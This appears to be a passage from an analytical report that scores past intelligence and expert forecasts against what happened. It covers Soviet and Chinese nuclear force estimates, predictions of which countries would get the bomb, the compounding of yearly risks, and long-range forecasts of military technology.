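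The ceilings on delivery vehicles made their number easier to predict than the number of warheads, because one missile could carry several warheads. From 1970 the agencies published high and low projections of the total number of nuclear weapons on Soviet delivery vehicles. The true number fell within the projected range every time from 1970 to 1977. The auditors credit these early successes to good estimates of how many warheads each ICBM would carry and how quickly the Soviet Union would deploy the new missiles.

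They call the accuracy of the mid-1970s forecasts lucky. The agencies expected each submarine missile to carry about half as many warheads as it eventually did, which lowered the forecast total. The agencies also expected new missiles with MIRVs to replace old ones much faster than they did, which raised it. These errors offset each other enough to keep the total inside the range.

Suppose, hypothetically, that analysts forecast 400 new submarine missiles with three warheads each, and the rival builds 200 with six each. The forecast total of 1,200 warheads is correct, but a navy that planned to track enough submarines for 400 missiles would have prepared for the wrong force. If the rival then built another 200 of the same missiles, it would have 2,400 warheads, twice what the analysts thought 400 missiles could carry. A correct total therefore gives little reason to trust the next forecast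 from the same method. The agencies needed to score the number of missiles and the warheads per missile separately.

The width of the range also matters. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, some intelligence projections in the 1970s had the Soviet Union reaching as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. It was then adding about 500 a year. At that rate, it would have had only about 7,200 after ten years, even if it had started with about 2,200, the size of the US ICBM arsenal in the mid-1970s. If the high projections that the auditors scored were close to 14,000, the fact that the Soviet Union stayed below them is only weak evidence that the forecasts were accurate.

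### Forecasts of modernization

Overconfidence is clearest in forecasts of how quickly the Soviet Union would replace its old weapons. In 1975 the agencies predicted that it would replace over 90% of its delivery vehicles by 1985, but it replaced under 60%. The 1989 auditors report that every projection in every NIE from 1974 through 1986 substantially overestimated the pace of modernization, whether it assumed a high, moderate or low level of Soviet effort.

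Even the low projections were too high. The agencies attached no probabilities to their projections, so a single miss would prove little. But a good set of projections should include what actually happens at least some of the time, and for 13 years these did not. They were biased towards fast modernization, and their range was too narrow to make up for the bias.

Forecasts made a year apart cover almost the same decade, so the 13 failures were not independent. The periods covered by the last forecasts were also far from over at the time of the audit. The 1985 estimate predicted that the Soviet Union would replace virtually its entire ICBM force within ten years, but by early 1989, more than a third of the way through, only about 10% was new. Replacement could still have sped up, and the Soviet collapse in 1991 prevented a fair test. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict*, which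 appears to be the same estimate, nevertheless states that nearly all of the deployed intercontinental forces "will be replaced" by the mid-1990s, with no word to indicate how likely this was.

The auditors give two main causes. Analysts expected new weapons to enter service earlier than they did, and expected the Soviet Union to deploy them faster than it did. They based their forecasts of deployment speed on the rapid build-up of the late 1960s, a rate the Soviet Union never came near again. The agencies had failed to foresee that build-up and then treated it as normal. Forecasts based on a rival's busiest years will nearly always overestimate how fast it deploys weapons.

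The error also survived because it was hard to see from one year to the next. If a missile is three years away in one estimate and still three years away in the next, the revision looks small, and only a comparison over many years shows that the date keeps slipping. The auditors therefore recommended that the estimate regularly compare each year's results with all the projections of the previous ten years. Even so, an audit can check little of a ten-year forecast in its first few years. In 1976, when the run of bad modernization forecasts was already two years old, Hewitt and his colleagues had found no discernible problems with recent force levels.

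### Dates of entry into service

The 1989 auditors also compared forecast and actual IOC dates for 17 weapon systems that the agencies had expected to enter service since 1970. Ten came later than forecast, six came about when expected, and one came earlier. If early and late errors were equally likely and the 11 wrong dates were independent, the chance of at least ten forecasts being too early would be

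(11 + 1) / 2¹¹ = 12 / 2,048 ≈ 0.006

A ten-to-one split in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so a two-sided sign test doubles this probability to about 0.012. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation if the assumption of independence holds.

The 11 errors were probably not independent. The same agencies made the forecasts, often with the same assumptions, and each of the auditors' three explanations for the early dates could apply to several weapons. The explanations were that analysts misunderstood what the Soviet military needed, that the Soviet Union slowed some programmes to comply with arms control, and that some programmes had serious and expensive technical trouble. If the 11 errors came from four independent causes, all of which made the forecasts too early, the two-sided probability would be 2/16, or 0.125, which is no longer strong evidence of a general bias.

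The result also depends on what counts as accurate, which the auditors' summary does not define. CIA's *1967's Estimative Record*, a review written five years after the estimates it covers, asks whether a forecast is wrong if the weapon arrives a year early or late, and if so, how wrong. A stricter rule would turn some of the six accurate dates into errors. If all six weapons had come slightly early, the split would be ten to seven, which is consistent with chance. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows why an audit should publish the gap in months for each weapon.

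The 17 systems also include only weapons that analysts had forecast, not any that took them completely by surprise. This could make analysts seem more prone to expecting weapons too early than they were. The modernization record shows the same tendency as the dates, but it is not independent evidence, because a weapon that arrives late also slows the replacement of old ones.

On balance, the evidence suggests that from 1970 US analysts usually expected new Soviet strategic weapons too soon. A reader in 1989 could have assumed the next weapon would arrive later than forecast, but the summary does not give the average delay, so the reader could not have known how much later. A correction based on forecasts from the 1970s and 1980s would also have made the good ICBM forecasts of 1954–57 worse.

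### Chinese warheads

US forecasts of China's nuclear forces have also erred in both directions. In an unclassified estimate of December 2001, the intelligence agencies projected that by 2015 China would have around 75–100 ICBM warheads deployed primarily against the United States. In its 2015 report to Congress, the Pentagon counted 50–60 Chinese ICBMs, some of which could not reach the US mainland and others of which carried more than one warhead. The forecast was probably somewhat too high, although the first figure counts warheads and the second counts missiles.

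The next error was much larger and in the opposite direction. In 2020 the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads and expected it to at least double over the next decade. By 2022 the Pentagon's own count had passed 400. The forecast was technically correct because of the words "at least", but a reader who planned for a doubling in ten years would have been badly misled. In 2021 the Pentagon raised the forecast to as many as 700 deliverable warheads by 2027 and at least 1,000 by 2030, and in 2022 it added that China would probably have about 1,500 by 2035 if it kept up its pace.

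China did not keep up that pace, at least for a while. The Pentagon counted more than 600 warheads in mid-2024, and in its December 2025 report it said the stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024 because production had slowed. It still expected more than 1,000 by 2030. The forecast for 2035 relied on a recent burst of growth, much as the Soviet modernization forecasts had relied on the late 1960s, and it is too early to say whether it will fail in the same way.

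These forecasts are harder to check than forecasts of Soviet silos, because China does not publish the size of its stockpile and satellite images show silos but not how many warheads are in storage. The Pentagon's forecasts have therefore mostly been compared with its own later estimates. Some of the apparent growth after 2020 may be a correction of the starting figure. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the stockpile at about 320 that year, which would make the rise to 400 much smaller.

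## Estimates of which countries would get nuclear weapons and long-range missiles

Forecasts of which countries will get the bomb are easier to score than forecasts of warhead numbers, because it is usually easier to find out whether a country has nuclear weapons than how many it has. In June 1957 the US agencies wrote a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on the "fourth country" problem, the question of who would get nuclear weapons after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, it was the first in a roughly annual series. The estimates generally looked ten years ahead. For example, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61*, from September 1961, covered the capabilities and intentions of non-communist countries "over the next decade".

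### US estimates from 1957 to 1966

Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored seven years of these estimates and found that close to 80% of the testable judgments about countries' nuclear intentions were correct. According to his *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*, the 199 testable judgments cover 34 countries and a European grouping. He counted a judgment as correct if the agencies put the odds of an event above 50% and it happened within the stated period, or below 50% and it did not. He could not score about a fifth of all the judgments because they used words such as "could" or "might".

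The average hides a sudden change. The agencies were right 39% of the time in 1957, 56% in 1958 and 92% in 1960, and they stayed above 80% in 1961 and 1963. Miller also compared the stated probabilities with what happened. The table leaves out probabilities that the agencies seldom used:

| Stated probability | 1957–58: judgments | 1957–58: share that happened | 1960–66: judgments | 1960–66: share that happened |
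|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0% | 35 | 9% |
| 20% | 3 | 0% | 25 | 16% |
| 75% | 17 | 35% | 33 | 76% |
| 95% | 5 | 80% | 11 | 82% |
| 100% | 14 | 43% | 31 | 94% |

In the 1950s the agencies were extremely overconfident, since fewer than half of the forecasts they stated without any doubt came true. In the 1960s they were well calibrated, though still a little overconfident at both ends of the probability scale. The full figures imply a Brier score of about 0.38 for 1957–58, far worse than always saying 50%, and about 0.12 for 1960–66.

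In Miller's counts, 18 of the 22 wrong judgments in 1957–58 were false positives, while the errors in 1960–66 comprised eight false positives and 13 false negatives. Someone who always predicted restraint would have been right in 58% of the 1957–58 cases, compared with 49% for the agencies. In 1960–66 the same rule would have been right in 64% of cases, compared with 87% for the agencies, so by then their accuracy reflected more than a general expectation of restraint.

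Most of the early false alarms concerned US allies and other friendly countries. The agencies wrongly attributed nuclear ambitions at least twice in the 1950s to Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. According to the Wilson Center, State Department analysts also thought early on that West Germany and even Sweden were likely to build nuclear weapons, but their worries about China and Pakistan were more accurate.

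### Why the estimates improved

Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures, and he tries to rule out other explanations for their improvement. When he compared judgments about the same country, those from the 1960s were still about 43 percentage points more likely to be correct, which suggests that the agencies had not just started assessing easier countries. The share of vague judgments was slightly higher in the 1950s, so the agencies do not seem to have kept their worst guesses out of the later scores by becoming vaguer. The improvement came in 1960, before Presidents Kennedy and Johnson took office, so it does not seem to be a result of their caring more than Eisenhower about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

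New staff do not seem to explain it either. Eight of the 13 people on the board that supervised the estimates in 1957 were still there in 1958 and 1960, yet accuracy rose by 36 points between those two years. The junior analysts may have changed, though, and may have mattered more. The first US spy satellites arrived at about the right time, but they concentrated on countries such as China, India and Israel, while the estimates improved most for the European allies and Japan. It is also hard to tell from a photograph of a reactor what a government intends to do with it.

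The best evidence that US intelligence agencies learned comes from the countries they identified as targets in 1958. After controlling for other differences, Miller found that judgments about these countries became 70 percentage points more likely to be correct. Judgments about other countries improved by only 14 points, which could have been chance. The agencies' Brier score for the targets fell from 0.52 to 0.065. If a general change in world politics had made forecasting easier, judgments about the other countries should have improved too.

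That comparison is less decisive than it looks because the estimates of the target countries had been terrible, which left much more room to improve. If analysts had simply become less alarmed about every country, their estimates would have improved most for the countries with the most false alarms, even without new information about them. Less alarm cannot be the whole explanation, though, because predictions that a country would seek nuclear weapons also became more accurate, rising from 44% to 84% correct.

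The agencies reviewed some of their past estimates. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* cites a 1960 CIA "validity study" of the July 1958 estimate, one of the reviews that Smith later described. A better-known review examined the failure to notice Israel's nuclear programme in time and recommended more reporting on the political motives of potential nuclear states. But it dates from January 1961, after the improvement had begun.

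Miller also checked whether analysts had been right for good reasons. From 1960 they correctly saw that West Germany would prefer a shared nuclear force under US leadership to a bomb of its own, and that the cost of a nuclear arsenal would matter to Japan. But they gave too much weight to treaty restrictions on West Germany and to public opposition in Japan. Their reasoning was mostly sound, which makes luck a less likely explanation for the scores.

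Like the forecasts of Soviet forces, the 199 judgments overlap heavily, so the evidence for learning amounts to one large change between two editions. But the improvement lasted. When Miller scored a similar estimate from 1974, 89% of its judgments were correct and its Brier score was 0.118.

### Intentions and technical ability

Studies that also cover technical progress disagree about which error is more common. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of a study by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, reports that the United States overestimated the progress of some countries and underestimated that of others. Bollfrass (2021) interprets their later article and a study by Jonas Schneider as showing a trend towards overestimates, with some underestimates, in *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*.

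Analysts who focus on what countries can build tend to predict too many nuclear powers, because more countries can build a bomb than want one. The June 1963 estimate *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* illustrates the temptation to focus on capability. Its first conclusion is that a minimal capability had "come increasingly within the reach of nonnuclear states". That was a reasonable judgment about technology, but readers could not infer from it which of those states would build weapons.

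Bollfrass's own earlier figures suggest the opposite. In a 2018 article for Good Authority, a political science website, he compared US, British, West German and East German intelligence during the Cold War. By his count, British and US estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while the continental European agencies were wrong half the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, and he treats the exaggerated claims about Iraq in 2003 as a major exception. The article doesn't give the number of estimates or the rule for scoring them, so it is hard to know how much of the difference from other studies comes from different definitions.

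Part of the disagreement may be about dates. In Miller's data, false positives outnumbered the opposite error by more than four to one in 1957–58, but after that the opposite error was somewhat more common, with 13 cases against eight false positives. A study mostly covering the 1950s would therefore find that analysts exaggerated, while one that began in 1960 would find them mildly complacent. Still, eight to 13 is far from one to ten. Miller scored intentions, while Bollfrass also scored how far programmes had got, and analysts may have been more likely to miss a secret facility than an ambition.

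Bollfrass (2021) examined US, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s and found that clear overestimates were a minority. The analysts usually described a country's current facilities accurately but had much more trouble with its plans. They admitted not knowing a country's intent far more often than not knowing its capability. More intelligence helped them describe facilities but did not reliably help them understand what a government wanted.

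US errors about India changed direction more than once. In October 1964, days after China's first nuclear test, US intelligence agencies thought India would more likely than not decide to develop nuclear weapons within a few years. They estimated that it could have about a dozen by 1970, but India had no such arsenal for another two decades. By August 1972, the agencies saw a roughly even chance that India would test a device within several years and call it peaceful. India did so in 1974, but by then the US was paying less attention and the agencies gave no warning. Afterwards, they expected India to build weapons sooner than it did, which Bollfrass thinks was partly to make up for missing the test.

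Analysts in all three countries had assumed that India would respect its agreements with foreign suppliers and not use their technology for an explosion. They had also paid so much attention to China's effect on India that they underrated India's other motives. Both mistakes were about India's intentions rather than its engineering. British and US assessments of Argentina missed an important capability, its secret uranium enrichment plant, but were largely right about its intentions. The British saw no evidence of a plan to build weapons, and US analysts concluded after the Falklands War that Argentina had little reason to want them.

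Many of the technical judgments were also conditional, which makes them hard to score. In 1965 British intelligence estimated that India could test a device 12 to 18 months after deciding to do so. Bollfrass considers this an overestimate, but nobody could have checked it in 1967 because India had not made the decision. West German intelligence mostly avoided this problem by reporting facts with little analysis, which gave it few chances to be wrong but also limited its usefulness.

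### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

The NIEs rarely looked more than ten years ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997, some of which ran until 2022. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Fifteen of the 47 counted as specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread, and the others were well-educated generalists.

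Each forecaster gave the probability that a country would officially declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years, after at least one verifiable test explosion. Each round covered 21 candidates, counting terrorist and other non-state groups as one. India, Pakistan and North Korea met the definition during the study. Israel had nuclear weapons but did not meet the definition because it never declared them.

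The table gives average Brier scores for the forecasters and for two simple rules:

| Years ahead | Share that happened | Always 0% | Always the base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 25 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Accuracy fell slowly as the forecast period lengthened. At five years, the specialists did no better than they would have by always predicting no change, because almost nothing changed. At 10 and 25 years, they clearly beat both the no-change rule and the base-rate rule, even though the base-rate rule uses information that nobody had at the time. The specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that did not. The generalists gave 52% and 13%.

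The specialists also gave fewer false alarms. When they gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong in 15 of 66 cases (23%), compared with 37 of 83 (45%) for the generalists. When they gave a probability below 50%, they missed an event 2% of the time, compared with 4% for the generalists. Both groups somewhat exaggerated the danger over 25 years, with average forecasts that were too high by 4 points for specialists and 6 points for generalists.

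Calibration was very good in both groups, with typical gaps of about 4 to 5 points for specialists and 5 to 6 for generalists. Much of this was easy to achieve, because the forecasters could choose only multiples of 10%, and 65% of all their answers, including those on a separate set of questions about borders, were zero. It took no special insight, for example, to see that Sweden was unlikely to test a bomb. The specialists' main advantage over the generalists was in discrimination.

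Specialists in border changes had no such advantage over other people on questions about whether countries would break up or their borders would move. Both groups scored 0.15 at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the requirements for building a bomb are better understood than the causes of secession. If so, long-range forecasts of technology may be more promising where engineers already know what has to be built.

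Sceptics can reasonably object that the researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance. Tetlock and colleagues responded by repeating the comparison using only the countries that went nuclear, then adding Iran, and then other countries that monitoring agencies were watching. The specialists stayed ahead each time. But all the successes still come from three countries, two of them neighbours that tested within weeks of each other. A specialist who took the nuclear risk in South Asia and North Korea seriously in 1997 would have looked very good whatever they thought about the rest of the world.

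Tetlock's earlier research had found experts especially overconfident about the distant future in their own fields. In this study, the experts spent about a minute on each country and still did well 25 years ahead, so long-range expert forecasts can succeed. The sample is too small to estimate how often they would.

### How yearly risks add up

A forecast for 25 years should follow from forecasts for shorter periods, but people are bad at making the connection. If the chance of an event is f in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one event in T periods is

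P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

The formula subtracts the chance that the event never happens from 1. Suppose a country has a 15% chance of testing a nuclear weapon in any given year. Its chance of not testing is 85% in the first year and 0.85³ = 61% over three years, so the chance of a test within three years is 39%.

Some people mistakenly add the 15% yearly chances and get 45% over three years. The same method would give an impossible 105% over seven years. Others average the yearly chances, or stay near the number they first thought of, and say 15%. That error is more dangerous for governments, because a threat that looks small every year can be large over the life of a weapons programme. On the official US scale, a 5% yearly chance is at the top of "almost no chance", but the chance rises to 40% over ten years and to 64% over 20 years, which is "likely".

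Forecasters in the 1988 and 1997 rounds gave higher probabilities for longer periods, but did not raise them enough. Tetlock and colleagues used each person's five-year forecast to calculate what the 10- and 25-year forecasts should have been. A forecaster who gave 10% for five years should have given 19% for ten and 41% for 25. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more gave longer-range forecasts below the calculated figures. Proliferation specialists came closest to those figures. Across all forecasters, the answers differed on average by 8 percentage points from the calculated figures and by 10 from those produced by simple addition.

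A forecast for several years that is lower than the formula's result is not always a mistake, because the yearly risks may not be independent. For example, an analyst might think there is an even chance that a country has a secret weapons programme, which would have a 30% chance of success each year if it exists. The chance of a weapon in the first year is 15%, as before. But over three years it is half of 1 − 0.7³, or 33%, rather than the 39% the formula gives. Each year without a test makes it more likely that there was never a programme, so the remaining risk falls. If the analyst learned that the programme existed, the three-year estimate would rise to 66%.

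### Scoring the 1999 missile estimate

A published estimate of September 1999, on foreign missile threats to the United States through 2015, shows how much a score can depend on definitions. The US agencies expected the country to face ICBM threats "most likely" from North Korea, "probably" from Iran and "possibly" from Iraq. (They also listed Russia and China, which already had such missiles, so including them would only make the score look better.)

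Neither Iran nor Iraq had an ICBM by the end of 2015. North Korea is harder to judge. It put a satellite into orbit in December 2012 with a large rocket that used much of the same technology as an ICBM, but it did not flight-test one until July 2017. The forecast was correct if the satellite launcher counts as enough of a threat, but wrong if a tested missile is required.

The estimate gave no percentages. If "most likely" means 85%, "probably" 70% and "possibly" 30%, the results are:

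| Country | Probability | Squared error if North Korea counts as a hit | Squared error if it counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 85% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Iran | 70% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Iraq | 30% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Average (Brier score) | | 0.20 | 0.43 |

The score goes from fairly good to terrible depending on what counts as a missile threat. Treating "possibly" as 30% is also generous, since the word could mean almost any probability above zero.

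The agencies put the three countries in a sensible order, and North Korea missed the deadline by less than two years on the stricter definition. Bollfrass, writing in Good Authority in 2018, credited US intelligence with warning decades earlier that North Korea would be able to reach the US mainland at about that time. An official planning missile defences would have found such a warning useful even if it was slightly early. By contrast, the British prediction in 1969 that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years was correct but little help to anyone who had relied on it, because India's test came five years and four months later.

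### Warnings that prevent what they predict

The United States invaded Iraq and overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003, which ended any chance that he would build an ICBM by 2015. Nobody can know whether he would otherwise have built one. Smith recognized this difficulty in 1969, and it is especially serious for nuclear forecasts, because governments ask for them in order to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

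Suppose analysts correctly judge that each of ten countries has a 70% chance of building nuclear weapons if left alone. Their government then uses threats, aid and alliances to stop half of those that would have gone ahead. Only three or four countries build the bomb, and the analysts look badly overconfident. An agency that recalibrated its forecasts on this record would give lower probabilities next time, and its government might then do less to stop countries from building nuclear weapons.

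Some warnings that look like false alarms were probably correct about what would have happened without US pressure. In another article, Miller argues that historians have been too quick to dismiss the fear that China's 1964 nuclear test would lead other countries to follow. Only India built an arsenal in response, but he thinks others held back largely because the United States recognised the danger and worked to prevent it.

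Later US pressure cannot explain most of the failures of 1957–58, however. It could have spoiled some of those forecasts, which covered the years up to 1967 or 1968. But forecasts from 1960 and 1961 were far more accurate, even though they covered nearly the same period and the same countries, which were under the same pressure. According to Miller's online appendix, the 1960 and 1961 estimates correctly predicted West German restraint without mentioning the importance of US opposition, so the analysts had not simply learned to allow for US policy. The earlier analysts had mainly misjudged what these governments wanted.

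Claims of prevention need checking, because otherwise any failed warning could be called a success. It helps to ask whether a country had a weapons programme before the pressure began, whether it changed course soon afterwards, and whether similar countries gave up without pressure. As another check, Tetlock and colleagues rescored their forecasts as if Iran, the one near miss their colleagues found plausible, had got the bomb between 2008 and 2022. The specialists' lead over the generalists grew slightly, so the specialists' good results did not depend on Iran's failure to build a bomb.

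Analysts could also avoid much of the problem when they write the forecast. They could give one probability for what will happen if other governments do nothing new, and another for what they actually expect. If a country has a 70% chance of building a bomb when left alone and 30% under pressure, and there is a 75% chance of pressure, the overall forecast is

0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%

The agency can score the 40% forecast against events whatever its government does, but to produce it, analysts would also have had to predict how their own government would respond to the warning. A minister deciding whether to act should use the 70% forecast, which assumes that nobody acts, but the agency can test it only in cases where that turns out to be true. The 1961 estimate was partly conditional in the same way, because it assumed that foreign help to the countries concerned would stay at its level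 at the time.

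## Long-range forecasts of military technology by experts

Intelligence agencies forecast what a particular rival will build, but armed forces also want to know what will be possible for anyone. A major weapon can take about two decades to go from concept to initial operational capability, and the science behind it may take another ten years. Planners therefore ask scientists, officers and defence analysts what will exist in 15 to 30 years. Several researchers have counted how many old forecasts of this kind came true.

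*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored predictions from the 1990s about land warfare in 2020, with ten senior US Army scientists as judges. For *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21*, Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008) interviewed senior Army scientists and engineers about STAR21, a study of future technologies that the National Research Council completed for the Army in 1992. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" in 1967. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) scored forecasts of many technologies, drawn from government documents and other sources.

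| Forecasts | Years ahead | Rule for a hit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 statements about land warfare in 2020 | about 20–30 | some technologically developed country has a fully tested system, a product on sale or an experimental system in use | 76%, with partial credit |
| 104 topics in the STAR21 review | about 15, some 30 | judges think the forecast was "about right" | about 25% |
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | 33 | judges' average rating is at least "good prediction" that has come true | about 45% |
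| Dated forecasts of many technologies | up to 10 | the event happens close to the forecast date | 38–39% |
| Dated forecasts of many technologies | 11 or more | the same | 14% |

The last two rows use Kott and Perconti's summary of the work by Fye and colleagues. In those rows, "close" means within 30% of the forecast period, so a 20-year forecast could be off by six years in either direction. Long-range forecasting looks excellent in the first row and nearly hopeless in the last, but much of the difference comes from the scoring rules.

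### What counts as a hit

Kott and Perconti took their 81 statements from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the papers of an Army project and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They left out claims that were too vague to assess or too sensitive to check in public sources. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so a forecast that a technology might be available if research went well became a statement that it would be available. Between four and ten judges assessed each statement and could give partial credit. When the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti usually took the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the judges who knew the field best.

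The average score was 76%. Of the 81 statements, 66 (81%) scored at least one half, and 59 (73%) scored more than that. Kott and Perconti also asked whether each statement pointed to a field that had made significant progress and was still attracting research, and 72 (89%) did. That measure may suit a research manager, but it counts forecasts as successes even when the weapons they predicted do not exist. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), a short paper for the NATO Defense College, Kott and Perconti put accuracy at "76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined", but it falls to 73% if only statements scoring more than one half count as accurate.

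The STAR21 review shows how far a definition can move the result. Its detailed lists contain 106 entries, two more than the 104 topics it reports, and neural nets appear under both "overestimated" and "wrong". The judges thought that 28 of the entries were about right and that STAR21 had underestimated progress on 6, overestimated it on 27, been wrong about 23 and missed 22 altogether. This gives a hit rate of 26%. But STAR21 made no forecast about the topics it missed, so it was about right on 28 of 84 actual forecasts, or 33%. Counting the six technologies that advanced faster than expected raises the rate to 40%, and counting the 27 that advanced more slowly raises it to 73%. That is close to Kott and Perconti's average, and not one of the judges' opinions has changed. (Some of the 27 would fail even the loosest rule, because the Army had dropped them.)

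Some of those opinions are also questionable. The judges approved of STAR21's forecast of integrated propulsion systems for vehicles because the approach was "going to happen", so they credited one forecast on the strength of another. They could also be harsh. They worked mostly from sections of a summary volume, and a few topics they called missed, such as very small drones, appear elsewhere in STAR21. They counted a simplified type of computer chip (RISC) as an error because it "came and went", although RISC chips run almost every smartphone. Their view that neural nets had not taken hold was reasonable in 2008 but would be plainly wrong now, so STAR21 had picked an important technology but got the date wrong.

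Albright's rule was much stricter than Kott and Perconti's. As Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, the judges rated each innovation from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and an innovation counted as a hit only if its average rating was 2 or lower. If seven of the eight judges gave an innovation a 2 and the last gave it a 3 ("not yet"), the average would be 2.125 and the innovation would count as a miss, though it would probably pass under Kott and Perconti's method.

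One of their 81 statements can pass or fail depending on the rule. The novel, from 1991, and the Army project both expected a "combat air platform" with tilt-rotors, which swivel so that an aircraft can take off like a helicopter and fly like an aeroplane. The US Marine Corps put such an aircraft, the V-22 Osprey, into service in 2007, but it mainly carries troops and cargo. Six of the seven judges gave the forecast half credit, perhaps for that reason, and the seventh gave it none. If its final score was one half, the verdicts are:

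| Rule | Verdict on the 1991 forecast |
|---|---|
| The score is at least one half | hit |
| The score is more than one half | miss |
| Any military tilt-rotor aircraft is in service by 2020 | hit |
| A tilt-rotor attack aircraft is in service by 2020 | miss |
| The first military tilt-rotor enters service within 30% of the forecast period (2011–2029) | miss, four years too early |

All of these rules are defensible. A planner who wanted to know whether troops would soon fly further and faster would choose the third, and one who feared a new kind of attack aircraft would choose the fourth. The Osprey had first flown in 1989, two years before the novel came out, so part of the forecast was that an existing aircraft would finish its tests.

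### Information technology and physical systems

In Kott and Perconti's study, the 38 forecasts about information scored 87% on average, and the 43 about physical systems scored 65%. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if a score of one half counts as a hit, and about 3.5% of the time if it does not. Among the forecasts about information, the average was 95% for sensing and information collection, 94% for cyber and electronic warfare, and 81% for command and control. Among those about physical systems, the averages for vehicles, protection and weapons for targets out of sight were between 66% and 75%, and the average for weapons for targets in direct view was only 50%.

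Albright found a similar gap in the forecasts from 1967. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields, which included defence. The judges gave some of their best ratings to the forecasts that businesses would use computers widely and that homes would receive satellite broadcasts. They gave some of their worst to the forecasts of human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap, reasonably effective defences against ballistic missiles. Albright argues that forecasters did better on computing because it was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so they could extend a trend.

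Weapons may have such trends too. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, measured how much energy weapons from longbows to tanks can direct at a target, per unit of time and per unit of the weapon's mass. This measure doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards. Kott thinks the second trend can help forecast future weapons, but he fitted the curve to weapons that already existed, which is much easier than forecasting. Someone who extended the old trend from 1830 to 2010 would have expected three doublings, an eightfold increase. The new trend gives 12 doublings, an increase of about 4,100 times, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of about 500.

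The gap between information and physical systems is probably real, but Kott and Perconti's numbers are weaker evidence for it than they appear. Their significance test treats the statements as independent, yet at least a dozen of the 81 mention unmanned aircraft, so one correct view of drones could produce many hits. The low score for direct-fire weapons is partly due to disagreement among the authors whose forecasts were scored. That group has only nine statements, and four of them form two contradictory pairs. One statement says that laser weapons will not be available on ground or air platforms, while another says that an aircraft will carry a laser able to destroy other aircraft. The second pair disagrees in the same way about electromagnetic guns. At most two of those four statements could be right, regardless of how good each author was at forecasting.

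A bigger problem is that both studies scored only the technologies that forecasters had mentioned. Lyons and colleagues also asked what STAR21 had left out, and found that the most important omissions were in computing and communications. STAR21 did not anticipate the World Wide Web, the spread of wireless communication or the huge growth in personal computers connected to the internet. It also underestimated progress in computer memory and distributed processing. Forecasters may therefore overlook the most in the same field where their forecasts most often come true. A US Air Force study published in 1995, three years after STAR21, did cover the internet, wireless networks and handheld satellite navigation, but by then the public was already using the first web browsers.

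Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that forecasters missed, which they call a profound limitation. They consider failing to foresee a technology to be as serious as making a false forecast, since a country may face a catastrophic surprise from a rival that developed it.

### Whether, when and where

Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only two, its method and its time horizon, had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend in the data, were the most accurate, but the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen at all. They conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. This makes sense for weapons, because an engineer may know that a design can work without knowing when a government will pay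 for it.

The forecasts that Fye and colleagues studied were as likely to put an event too early as too late, but US forecasts of new Soviet weapons after 1970 were nearly always too early when they were wrong. So technology does not, as a rule, arrive later than experts expect, and an agency should not correct every date by the error in its Soviet forecasts. However, an event that never happens has no date to compare with the forecast. If Fye and colleagues excluded such events, their comparison omits some of the most over-optimistic forecasts.

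Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, wrote a related report for the US defense secretary's office in 2012, when she worked for the Tauri Group, an analysis company. According to New Space Economy, a website about the space industry, her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checked 1,055 of them against later evidence, but could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate. The site's list of the nine attributes includes where a forecast came from and which region it was about. Neither had a significant effect, so forecasts about other countries might seem as reliable as forecasts about one's own.

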